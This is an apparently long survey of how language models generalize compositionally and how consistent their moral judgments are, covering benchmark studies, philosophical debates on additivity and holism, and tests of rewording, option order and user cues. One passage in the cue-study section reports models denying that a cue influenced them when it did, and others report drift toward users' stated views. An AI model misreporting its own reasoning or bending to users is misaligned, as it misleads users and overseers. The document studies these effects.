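OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 27 when it controlled a column, and less than 1 when it controlled four random cells. In the random condition, its programs almost always produced the right grids, so someone who saw only the outputs would have given it nearly full marks. But the programs were lookup tables that contained nearly as much as the full list of grids. Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may find the rule more often.

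*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a test can also overstate a network's ability to generalize compositionally even when none of the test's combinations occur in the training data. The researchers trained small networks, similar in design to GPT-2, to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. One operation keeps only the vowels and another picks the most frequent letter. For "banana", both orders give "a", so a network that has learned one order can get the other right without learning to combine the operations.

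Networks that gave only a final answer got 70 to 80 percent right when every test sequence had an equivalent of this kind in training, and almost none right when no test sequence did. Gemma 3-1B showed the same effect, as did Llama 3-8B when predicting the output of computer programs. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new, not just its wording.

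Networks that wrote out every intermediate step did much better, and were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length. But they too got worse when operations appeared in different positions or contexts in the test than in training (uneven module coverage). For example, they made errors when an operation that seldom came first in training often came first in the test.

### Adding more parts

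Models can also fail because a task combines too many familiar parts. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks on web pages assembled from simple components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85 to 19 percent, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97 to 46 percent.

Some decline is inevitable because each added component is another chance to make a mistake. If every component carried the same independent risk of error, the scores at three components would imply about 65 and 92 percent at eight. The actual scores are much lower, so the models seem to have trouble handling the components together. When Li and colleagues had the models split each page into smaller pieces and learn from attempts on those, success at eight components rose to 61 and 88 percent, close to the scores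 expected if errors were independent. The splitting may not account for all of the improvement, since the method also let the models check their attempts and retry.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, from November 2026, also relies on splitting up the problem. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model reads and which tools it can use. The harness they favor keeps long material outside the model's prompt and lets the model write code that sends small pieces of it to fresh copies of the model. With this harness, Qwen3-30B learned from short tasks and then handled versions 2 to 64 times longer, generally much better than the same model without a harness.

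One direct test of combination used 87 tasks that a specially trained version of Qwen3.8-27B solved individually 97.5 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have finished about 90 percent of chains of four tasks, but it finished only 55.2 percent. After further training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it finished 77.5 percent. Merely hinting that it should do this made its performance worse. A low score on long combinations may therefore reflect how a system divides up the work as well as what the underlying model can do, and a fair report should describe both.

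### The reversal curse

Models can also fail to reverse a fact they learned in training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could not then name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. In the same paper, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

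The reversal curse affects what a model recalls from training. If the fact is in the prompt, models can generally reverse it. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues found that also training a model on reversed text greatly reduces the problem. The curse therefore seems to be a side effect of learning from text in one direction, rather than a general inability to reverse a relation. It's less clear how much it affects the leading models of late 2026. The original celebrity questions are no longer a good test, because people discussing the original paper have repeated its best-known example across the web in both directions.

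The reversal curse should rarely matter for moral test cases, because their prompts usually state all the facts. It also differs from swapping agent and patient. "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben's mother is Ana" state the same fact, but "Ana lied to Ben" and "Ben lied to Ana" describe different events, so a model should not infer one from the other.

### What carries over to moral cases

A tester can't assume that a theft followed by a confession is new to a web-trained model, since novels and court reports are full of such cases. Unusual combinations are less likely to have appeared in the training data. The tester could also invent a kind of act and define it in the prompt, much as an example gives "zup" its meaning.

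Even an unusual combination is a poor test if its verdict is too easy to guess. Suppose Ana steals Ben's bicycle and then lies to him about it. A model that judges theft wrong will judge Ana's conduct wrong even if the lie doesn't affect its output. This is the moral counterpart of Pruthi and colleagues' equivalent sequences, and a yes-or-no verdict on such a case is little evidence that the model can combine anything.

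A tester also has to check that the model can judge each act on its own. If it misjudges a lie followed by a repayment, that may be because it misjudges repayments generally. In most stories people make amends after doing wrong, so the model's training data may contain very few repayments that come before the lie. A strange verdict on that order could come from the lack of examples rather than an inability to combine the two acts.

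The hardest part of these tests to adapt for moral judgments is the set of correct answers. SCAN's rules give one correct output for every command. Even in these artificial languages, scoring required some choices, such as which notation to accept in COGS and how to group the words in "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". No comparable set of rules determines how bad it is to lie and then repay the money, so a tester has to assume one before concluding that a model combined the two acts incorrectly.

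## Whether moral judgment should be compositional

A tester could make assumptions of very different strengths about how a lie and a repayment combine in a moral judgment. Almost every moral philosopher accepts the weakest of these assumptions, but many reject the strongest.

In the table below, *v*(*a*, *b*) is a judge's rating of someone's conduct in a case with features *a* and *b*, and a higher rating means better conduct. The demands are listed from weakest to strongest.

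| Demand | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same relevant features, same verdict | If *x* and *y* have the same relevant features, *v*(*x*) = *v*(*y*) | Ana's lie about a red car and Ben's identical lie about a blue one get the same rating |
| Monotonicity | If *a*′ is worse than *a*, *v*(*a*′, *b*) ≤ *v*(*a*, *b*) | A lie about failing brakes rates no better than a lie about a worn seat |
| Separability | *v*(*a*, *b*) > *v*(*a*′, *b*) exactly when *v*(*a*, *c*) > *v*(*a*′, *c*) | If repaying Ben improves the rating of one lie, it improves the rating of every lie |
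| Additivity | *v*(*a*, *b*) = *v*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) | Repaying Ben improves the rating of every lie by the same amount |

The demands differ in how tightly they constrain the rating of an untested case. Suppose a model rates Ana's lie about the seat at −3, the same lie followed by repayment at −1, and her lie about the brakes at −8, and must now rate the brake lie followed by repayment. The first demand allows any rating, provided that anyone else in Ana's position gets the same one. Monotonicity requires a rating from −8 to −1, if we grant that lying about brakes is worse than lying about seats and that not repaying is worse than repaying. Separability also excludes the two endpoints, because repayment and the subject of the lie each changed the rating in the tested cases and so must each change it here. Additivity requires exactly −6.

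Monotonicity applies only where we know in advance which version of a feature is worse. Separability applies to every feature and doesn't require us to know this, but a version that is worse in one case must be worse in every case. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) treats separability as the part of additivity that remains when we can rank values but not measure them. Yes-or-no verdicts will often violate separability, since a lie can make otherwise innocent conduct wrong but can't change the verdict on a theft, which is already wrong.

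### The same features, the same verdict

The first demand rests on supervenience, the thesis that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If Ana's lie was wrong and Ben's wasn't, the two lies must differ in some other way. R. M. Hare defended a related principle, universalizability, which goes back to Kant. It requires anyone who condemns Ana's lie to condemn every lie that is like it in the relevant respects, including their own.

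Supervenience alone is a weak requirement, since any two real lies differ in some way, even if only in their date. A lookup table that described every possible case in full detail and gave each an arbitrary verdict would satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), all sides generally agree that such a list contains no moral principles, partly because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

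We can therefore apply the demand only after we say which features are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who lies to strangers but never to friends. That person is consistent if the principle is "don't lie to your friends", though the principle may not be impartial. A tester can avoid most such disputes by changing only details that almost no one thinks are relevant, such as names and paint colors.

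Even philosophers who reject moral principles accept that judging two cases differently requires a relevant difference between them. They disagree with their opponents about how much the judge has to know about that difference. Some philosophers require a principle that separates the cases, some require only a reason, and some think it is enough that a difference exists, even if the judge can't identify it.

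### Wholes worth more or less than their parts

*Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) illustrates additivity with the example of a life, which consists of its days. The simplest view, and an appealing one, is that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days. But many people would prefer a life that gets better to one with equally good days in the reverse order.

The classic argument against additivity is in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, but that the object has little or none if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness alone can't explain the difference, because being conscious of something dull is worth very little. The value must come from the combination, which Moore called an organic unity.

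His example is a problem for other rules besides addition. Suppose that a painting and a heap of gravel are both worth nothing while no one is looking. When a viewer is added, the combination with the painting is valuable and the one with the gravel isn't. A rule that uses only the values of the parts and their order can't get both cases right, because its inputs are the same in each. The formula *v*(lied, then repaid) = *f*(*v*(lied), *v*(repaid), order) has this limitation.

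In language, by contrast, each part contributes its whole meaning, which carries far more information than a number. A moral rule could likewise depend on what the parts are, as well as on how good or bad they are. For example, a model might rate a lie and a smashed window as equally bad, yet rate a full confession as repairing more of the damage from the lie than from the window. On Moore's view, this pair of judgments need not be mistaken.

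Moore also held that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. He thought that inferring from the value of the whole that each part has become more valuable would be like inferring that each stone in a pair is two stones. He was less sure whether adding something bad could improve a whole, but he considered it possible.

A view that Brown attributes to Kant has this consequence. It says that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Brown illustrates it with these values:

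| Person | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 3 | 1 |
| Vicious | −3 | −1 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, which breaks separability. This reversal also breaks monotonicity if we count unhappiness as the worse state. A test of monotonicity should therefore use a feature whose direction is hard to dispute in the case at hand, such as undeserved harm.

Brown nevertheless thinks philosophers have exaggerated the conflict between such views and additivity, because we can make almost any set of values add up if we are free to choose the parts. "Virtuous and happy" implies three weaker statements: the person is not both virtuous and unhappy, not both vicious and unhappy, and not both vicious and happy. If these have the values −1, 1 and 3, they add up to 3, which matches the table. The same method gives the other three entries.

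Nobody could judge these parts separately, though, since no one is merely "not vicious and happy". Brown concludes that additivity matters only when at least some parts can exist on their own, as half of a painting can. Ana's lie and a gift to charity can each exist on their own, but repaying Ben for the lie cannot, because without the lie there is nothing to repay. If a tester asks a model to rate "Ana repaid Ben" by itself, the model will probably rate the settling of an ordinary debt, which is a different act.

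The parts also must not overlap. A rule that adds up "Ana lied to Ben" and "Ana deceived Ben" counts much of the same wrong twice. Brown gives the extreme case, in which adding a thing to itself makes *v*(*X*) equal 2*v*(*X*), so everything is worth zero.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* goes further than Brown and casts doubt on Moore's principle itself. But a tester who wants to treat a departure from addition as an error needs a positive argument that values add, not just doubts about Moore's principle.

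### The additive fallacy

A minimal pair can seem to show whether a feature matters in general, and philosophers use pairs in this way. In 1975, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Neither man seems morally worse, so Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter here, and therefore can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

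Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the last step. If a difference has no effect in one pair of cases, it follows that it has no effect in another only if each factor makes the same contribution everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes his description of the hidden assumption that an act's moral status is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. The entry also reports two of his objections. First, someone else could construct an equally careful pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, and if both arguments were valid, killing would be both worse than letting die and no worse. Second, Kagan asks why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined by some other function.

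Multiplication is a serious alternative. Suppose Ana gives Ben a false assurance about the car, and her conduct is as bad as the harm multiplied by her responsibility for it. Let the harm be 2 for the seat and 8 for the brakes:

| What Ana knew | Responsibility | Seat | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew about the fault | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| She half suspected it | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| She had no way of knowing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

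The gap between seat and brakes shrinks from 6 to 3 in the second row, so additivity fails, although the ranking is unchanged. In the third row the two are tied, so separability fails too. Monotonicity holds throughout, because the brakes never come out better than the seat. A tester who used only the third row would wrongly conclude that harm doesn't affect the judge's verdicts.

*A Dilemma for Reasons Additivity* notes that the additive model supports the use of contrast cases and fits the experience of being pulled in two directions by competing considerations. Without the additive model, a minimal pair still provides evidence, but less of it. If changing one feature changes a language model's verdict, that feature matters to the verdict in that setting, but if the verdict stays the same, the feature may still matter in other settings.

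### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favor of one act, count against another, and have no bearing on a third. The opposite view, atomism, holds that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason on the same side wherever it occurs. Dancy took Hare's universalizability to imply atomism, though that reading of Hare is disputed.

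*Moral Particularism* begins with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favor if you are protesting a law that shouldn't exist. And if you have promised not to keep your next three promises, it is far from clear that having made the third is any reason to keep it.

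According to holism, context can change whether something counts as a reason at all, not only whether other reasons outweigh it. If Ana bluffs in a game of poker with Ben, her deception is not wrong at all, because it is part of the game. We don't think of it as a slight wrong outweighed by the fun of playing. Holists also distinguish reasons from enablers, the conditions that allow reasons to count. If Ana makes Ben a promise, her promise is a reason for her to keep it. The absence of duress enables the promise to be a reason, but is not itself a reason to do what she promised.

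Dancy also objects to judging a feature's contribution by imagining it as the only relevant one. He compares this to measuring a football player's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with no one else on the field. An additivity test does something similar when it uses ratings of single acts to predict the rating of a pair. If holism is right, even accurate ratings of single acts may predict the pair's rating poorly.

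Dancy goes much further and concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all, a view called particularism. He holds that an experienced judge knows the range of ways cruelty can matter, just as a competent speaker knows the range of uses of "and". In "two and two make four", for example, "and" does not join two statements. The comparison helps testers because a word with several uses can still contribute to its sentences in an orderly way.

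### Rules that allow for holism

Dancy's opponents, called generalists, have several replies. One is to build the exceptions into the principle, so that it covers only promises that were not extracted by force and don't require anything immoral. Dancy answers that the result is no longer a reason to act, only a guarantee that a reason is present. This distinction may matter to a theory of reasons, but it matters much less to someone predicting verdicts, because a guarantee is enough for that purpose.

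Another reply is that some moral considerations always count the same way, even if others don't. W. D. Ross held that some duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, always count, while others derive from them and count only in some cases. Roger Crisp held that the virtues always count, so that an act's being honest or kind is always a reason in its favor. Dancy objects that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but the torturer's work means that this is no reason to do it. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position, weak particularism, on which only some features can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

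A more important reply for testing is that holism, even if true, does not rule out rules. Kant's view of happiness in Brown's table makes this easy to check. Let *g* be 1 for a virtuous person and −1 for a vicious one, and let *h* be 1 for a happy person and −1 for an unhappy one. Then

value = 2*g* + *g* × *h*

gives all four entries. For a vicious, happy person, it gives −2 − 1 = −3. Happiness changes sides, just as holism allows, yet one short formula covers every case. In an actual test, the formula might say that deception counts against an act unless everyone involved has agreed to a game of bluffing. A model that followed this rule would be holistic and entirely predictable.

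According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy argues that if holism is true, any moral principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness just is pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malice cancels the value of pleasure.

In 2007, Selim Berker raised another objection to particularism. A combinatorial function takes all the reasons in a case, along with which side each supports, and returns the overall verdict. Berker argued that particularists have to say no finite formula expresses this function. But then it is hard to understand what it means for a reason to "count in favor" of anything, since there is no general account of how a reason's counting in favor affects the verdict.

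Other philosophers have looked for principles that tolerate exceptions. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little read it as a defeasible rule, one that holds in normal conditions. Their reading also covers lying in poker, where the usual reason for the rule is absent.

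Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people could not reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Critics reply that people know plenty in other areas without principles of this kind, and that even a wise person's judgment may fail in an entirely new situation. Both sides can accept that the ordinary judgments most test cases call for require some regularity. They mainly disagree about whether that regularity ever amounts to a complete set of rules.

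### Whether moral truths hang together

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) questions whether moral truths are systematic. It starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web that lies don't fit into. If so, a model trained on incomplete and partly false text could use the connections to fill gaps and correct errors.

Queloz uses "systematicity" to mean that the truths in some area are consistent, meaning they don't contradict one another, and coherent, meaning they support one another and we can infer some from others. He borrows an example from Nicholas Rescher, in which an X is in the left-hand square of the middle row of a tic-tac-toe grid. If the statement that the X is not in the right-hand column is deleted, we can infer it from two others: the X is in neither the top nor the bottom row, and it is not in the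 right-hand square of the middle row.

Queloz doubts that moral truths have this kind of redundancy. He argues from value pluralism, which he breaks down into four claims: there are many distinct values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality; they often conflict; when they do, there is often no common unit or general rule for trading one against another; and so we should not expect truths about values to form a single system.

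Pluralists think that two conflicting moral beliefs can both be true, whereas a conflict between two beliefs about geography is evidence that at least one is false. Suppose Ana lies to Ben to keep a secret that her sister trusted her with. She may have owed Ben honesty and also owed her sister silence. Even if she was right to protect her sister, her obligation to Ben remains, which is why she may still regret the lie and apologize. If pluralists are right, making a model's verdicts consistent by removing one of these obligations would make them less accurate.

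Queloz concludes that models will find it harder to get beyond their training data in ethics than in geography. This applies even to Kaleido, a model built to represent conflicting values. When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido lists honesty and the friend's well-being as considerations, but this does not determine which should prevail. Queloz thinks the person who has to act should decide, because weighing the values expresses what matters most to that person. For example, the right choice between philosophy and consulting can differ from person to person.

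By "systematicity", Queloz means a relation between truths, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn mean a relation between abilities. Neither requires the other. A model could be able to judge both Ana's lie to Ben and Ben's lie to Ana even if no moral truth followed from any other. And someone who had memorized a perfectly coherent list of moral truths might be unable to judge a sentence that wasn't on it. Queloz's argument is therefore no reason to excuse a model that confuses the liar with the victim.

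It does bear on whether a model's verdicts should fit together, but how far is less clear. The conflicts he describes have the form "in light of honesty, Ana should tell Ben, and in light of loyalty, she shouldn't." Those statements don't contradict each other, but we lack a way to infer the overall verdict from them. So his examples are better evidence against coherence than against consistency. They also differ from a typical test failure, in which a model gives opposite overall verdicts on two people who did the same thing for the same reasons.

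Some inferences also remain valid under pluralism. If two lies are equally kind and equally loyal but one does more harm to an innocent person, it is worse in one respect and better in none. We can rank them without weighing harm against loyalty, so monotonicity still holds. Additivity is much harder to defend, because it needs a common unit. Queloz says only that moral truths are "at least partly" asystematic, and he grants that we can compare values rationally without a single scale. His view is therefore compatible with local order, which may be all that a test needs.

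His point about personal choice is strongest for first-person decisions. If two people who differ only in their priorities ask for career advice, a model may reasonably advise them differently. This is consistent with the first demand if their priorities count as relevant features. It is harder to see why Ana's priorities should determine whether she wronged Ben, and changing only her name gives the model no information about her priorities.

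People should face the same difficulty in filling gaps, yet they manage to judge new cases. Particularists say that experience teaches people what to look for without giving them rules. A model might learn similarly from a wide enough range of cases. Queloz allows that models may find other ways to generalize beyond their training data, so his argument gives a reason to expect less help from coherence but doesn't prove that models can't judge unfamiliar cases well.

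### Which failures are defects

How serious a mismatch between verdicts is depends on which demand it breaks:

| Failure | Who would call it a defect |
|---|---|
| The model condemns Ana's lie but excuses Ben's identical one | Nearly everyone, including particularists |
| Ben suffers more harm, nothing else changes, and the verdict gets milder | Nearly everyone, provided the harm counts against the lie in this case |
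| A lie and a smashed window rate the same alone, but differently after a confession | Those who think the values of the parts fix the value of the whole |
| Repayment improves the rating of one lie and worsens that of another | Defenders of separability, and holists if no difference between the cases explains it |
| The rating for a lie and a gift is not the sum of their separate ratings | Only defenders of additivity |

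The first two failures are the safest to score as errors. The second still depends on the case, since a holist could describe one in which a harm counts in favor of an act. But the holist would have to identify something that reverses the harm's significance, and changing only the size of a repair bill introduces nothing that would do so.

If a model counts a repayment in someone's favor in one case and against them in another, evaluators need to compare the two descriptions. If Ana pays Ben back on condition that he doesn't warn the next buyer about the brakes, the payment is hush money, and the model is right to judge her more harshly for it. If the two repayments differ only in the make of the car, holism doesn't justify the change in judgment.

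Failures of additivity are best treated as information about how a model combines acts. People don't simply add up good and bad deeds either, and doing so relies on a controversial moral assumption. Even a defender of additivity would have to check the rating scale before calling a non-additive rating an error, because two acts that each rate 6 on a wrongness scale from 1 to 7 can't be rated 12 together.

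## Consistency under rewording and irrelevant changes

Most tests of moral consistency are invariance tests, which count how often a verdict flips after a change that shouldn't matter. Existing studies have varied the following:

| What changes | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Ana lied to Ben" becomes "Ana told Ben something she knew was false" | The verdict |
| Option order | "Ana acted wrongly" moves from the first line to the second | The content of the chosen option |
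| Answer labels | "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | The content of the chosen option |
| Narrator's voice | "I lied to Ben" becomes "Ana lied to Ben" | Who is to blame |
| User's identity | The person asking is a judge or a debt collector | The rating of the act |
| Added cue | "It would make me happy if you sided with Ana" | The verdict |
| Conversation length | The facts arrive in one message or over several | The advice |
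| Instructions | The model explains itself before its verdict or after it | The verdict |

If a model's judgment flips when only the labels or option order change, that is plainly an error, because neither carries any information about Ana or Ben. Flips caused by changing the narrator, user or cue are harder to interpret, since these can carry information.

### Option order and labels

A model with no firm view about two options may always pick the first one, or always pick the one labeled B. In 2024, Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, separated these habits with three kinds of swap. They gave twelve models 1,367 moral questions, about half of which had an obvious answer. Each habit makes a model look consistent under one swap and inconsistent under the others:

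| Swap | Model that always picks the first line | Model that always picks B |
|---|---|---|
| The texts trade places and the labels stay put | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The labels trade places and the texts stay put | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Each text moves together with its label | Inconsistent | Consistent |

On the questions without an obvious answer, Llama-2-13B mostly picked B. It chose the same action 90 percent of the time when each text moved with its label, but only 11 percent of the time when the labels moved alone. Gemma-2B mostly picked the same line, scoring 88 percent when the labels moved alone and 40 percent or less on the other two swaps. Either model would have seemed consistent if tested only on the swap where it scored highest. Mixtral-8x7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored between 85 and 89 percent on all three swaps. After adjusting for label and position bias, Zhou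 and colleagues put the average consistency of the twelve models at 85 percent on the clear questions and 61 percent on the others.

A model's preference for an option label can also look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg re-examined a study of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. In that study's data, choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, and the old about three times as often as the young. Llama 2 7B favored "Case 1", so it seemed to prefer saving more people and saving the old over the young. When the labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always picked "(B)", and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Similarly, if a test about Ana and Ben always lists "Ben acted wrongly" as option B, a model that favors B will seem biased against Ben.

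Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and presented each one in 16 formats. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 for only 12.6 percent of the dilemmas. This measure is strict because a single different answer counts as a failure, while switching to "(A)" and "(B)" changed only 20 percent of the model's answers. The models also did well in every format when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, so the instability seems to come more from close choices than from trouble following the format. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier.

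### Rewording and retelling

The largest study of rewording, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a real conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of four models judged every original post three times. It could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to decide. The model's most common answer became its reference verdict for that post.

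A fifth model then wrote altered versions of each post. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added a remark about something like the weather. Point-of-view edits removed the forum's vocabulary and retold the story in the first or third person. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, next to each model's noise floor:

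| Model | Noise floor | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely noise, but this may slightly understate the effect. GPT-4.1's judgments flipped at almost twice the rate of its noise floor. That floor is itself high, because it counts a post whenever any of the three runs disagreed, and a single new run would differ from the majority less often. Surface edits probably have a small effect, but a new point of view has a much larger one.

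Verdicts flipped most often in close cases. Those that blamed everyone or no one flipped about half the time, compared with 9 percent of those that blamed the other person. In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine questioned her request for Earl Grey tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. Across the whole dataset, self-justification also raised the share of verdicts against the narrator, but by only 1.9 percentage points.

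Changing the instructions also had a large effect. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5 percent. When the models received only the post, with no instructions, 55 percent of their verdicts differed from the originals, and they blamed the narrator in 9 percent of cases instead of 38 percent.

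Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this to show that instructions matter more than anything in the story. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the 100 posts so that GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of them, and those verdicts flip most. The 55 percent figure is also less reliable because another model had to work out a verdict from each free-form answer, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66 percent of the time. Still, such disagreement is unlikely to explain so large a drop in blame for the narrator.

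A smaller study found much more stability. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five newer models ten cases in two wordings each. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, both with and without thinking mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The questions called for a yes or no, which leaves less room for flips than five possible verdicts. Ten pairs are also very few, since a model that gave matching verdicts on only 75 percent of rewordings would still match on at least nine of ten about a quarter of the time.

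At the other extreme, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent in *Incoherent by Design?*. They tested whether a model stays consistent within one ethical stance, which could be deontology (judging acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (judging acts by their results) or virtue ethics (focusing on character). They gave three small models 36 prompts, with three framings of each of four scenarios for each stance. They then translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs of them for conflicts.

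The 78 percent comes from seven of nine pairs in a single scenario, about telling a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. Across all four scenarios, the results for individual models add up to conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics.

Even these lower rates are hard to interpret, because the framings were not neutral rewordings. One prompt describes the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above protecting a vulnerable person. The question in both is whether this is morally correct, so the answers should differ because the acts are opposite. One of the conflicts that Nokhiz and colleagues print is also doubtful, because its two answers could both be true. In one, the verdict depends on motives and consequences, and in the other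 it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

### Who is asking, and what they want

In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) tested whether a user's job affects a model's moral ratings. In each of 12,000 conversations, a scripted user spent four messages discussing work in one of 20 professions, without giving any moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100.

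GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points depending on the user's profession. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's largest gap was 22 points, also for breaking the law, while it rated killing close to 100 for every profession. GPT-4.1 mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss. Some of this variation may be reasonable because the question is vague. "Breaking the law" covers both jaywalking and fraud, and a model may rate the kind of lawbreaking the user deals with at work. A more specific act, such as Ana's lie about the brakes, would be less open to interpretation.

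Madur varied the people in the case instead of the user. Each of ten cases had three versions, which differed in traits such as nationality, race, age or criminal history. Without thinking mode, the five models each gave mixed verdicts on one to three cases. With thinking mode, each gave mixed verdicts on one, so three models improved, but only by one or two cases each. Some of the traits, such as criminal history, could matter morally in some cases.

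Users also hint at the answer they want. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, measured how such hints affect models' moral choices. In their main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death. They ran each choice with no cue, with a cue favoring one group, and with the same cue favoring the other. The cues included the user's preference, a survey result, and three worked examples in which the favored group was saved despite being smaller.

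On average, a cue shifted the share of choices by 15 percentage points. The shift was 18 points on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes, and 12 on DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday conflicts. Rerunning the same questions without a cue shifted choices by only 1 to 2.5 points.

The paired cues also exposed biases that a test without them would miss. On the first two tasks, cues shifted judgments more easily in one direction than the other in about 40 percent of the conditions that looked neutral without a cue. Some cues backfired. Given a choice between saving five young people and six old ones, DeepSeek V3.2 normally chose the old, but a cue in their favor led it to choose the young in six of eight runs. When Blandfort and colleagues asked models about significant backfires like this, the models identified the cue but 78 percent of the time denied that it had affected them.

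### Longer conversations

A forced choice may exaggerate the effect of a hint, because a model with no preference must still pick an option. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, let models answer freely. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four leading models from early 2026 or earlier. In each conversation, the user described a dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't act) to 1 (definitely act).

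When the user stated a view at the start, GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, at most 6.5 percent of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. These averages can hide large shifts in particular cases, the largest of which was 1.5 points, three quarters of the scale. They also aren't comparable to the 12 to 18 points in the cue study, which measured changes in how often a model picked an option, not in the strength of its advice.

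Small talk about the weather had no effect on the advice, which fits the small effect of surface edits on the Reddit posts. When the two reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. When both came in one message, their order made no significant difference on average. Overall, reversing the order flipped the advice between acting and not acting in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons between two messages instead of giving them in one flipped it in 10 to 24 percent. Tennant and colleagues used a single random seed for each model, so some of these flips may be noise, but noise would not explain why the later reason consistently got more weight.

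### Newer models and thinking modes

Some evidence suggests that newer models are steadier, but little of it comes from running the same test on old and new models. Tennant and colleagues did test two generations of Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of order flips of the four models in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better, though it still leaned toward the user's view. The newest models in any of these studies are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from these results how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

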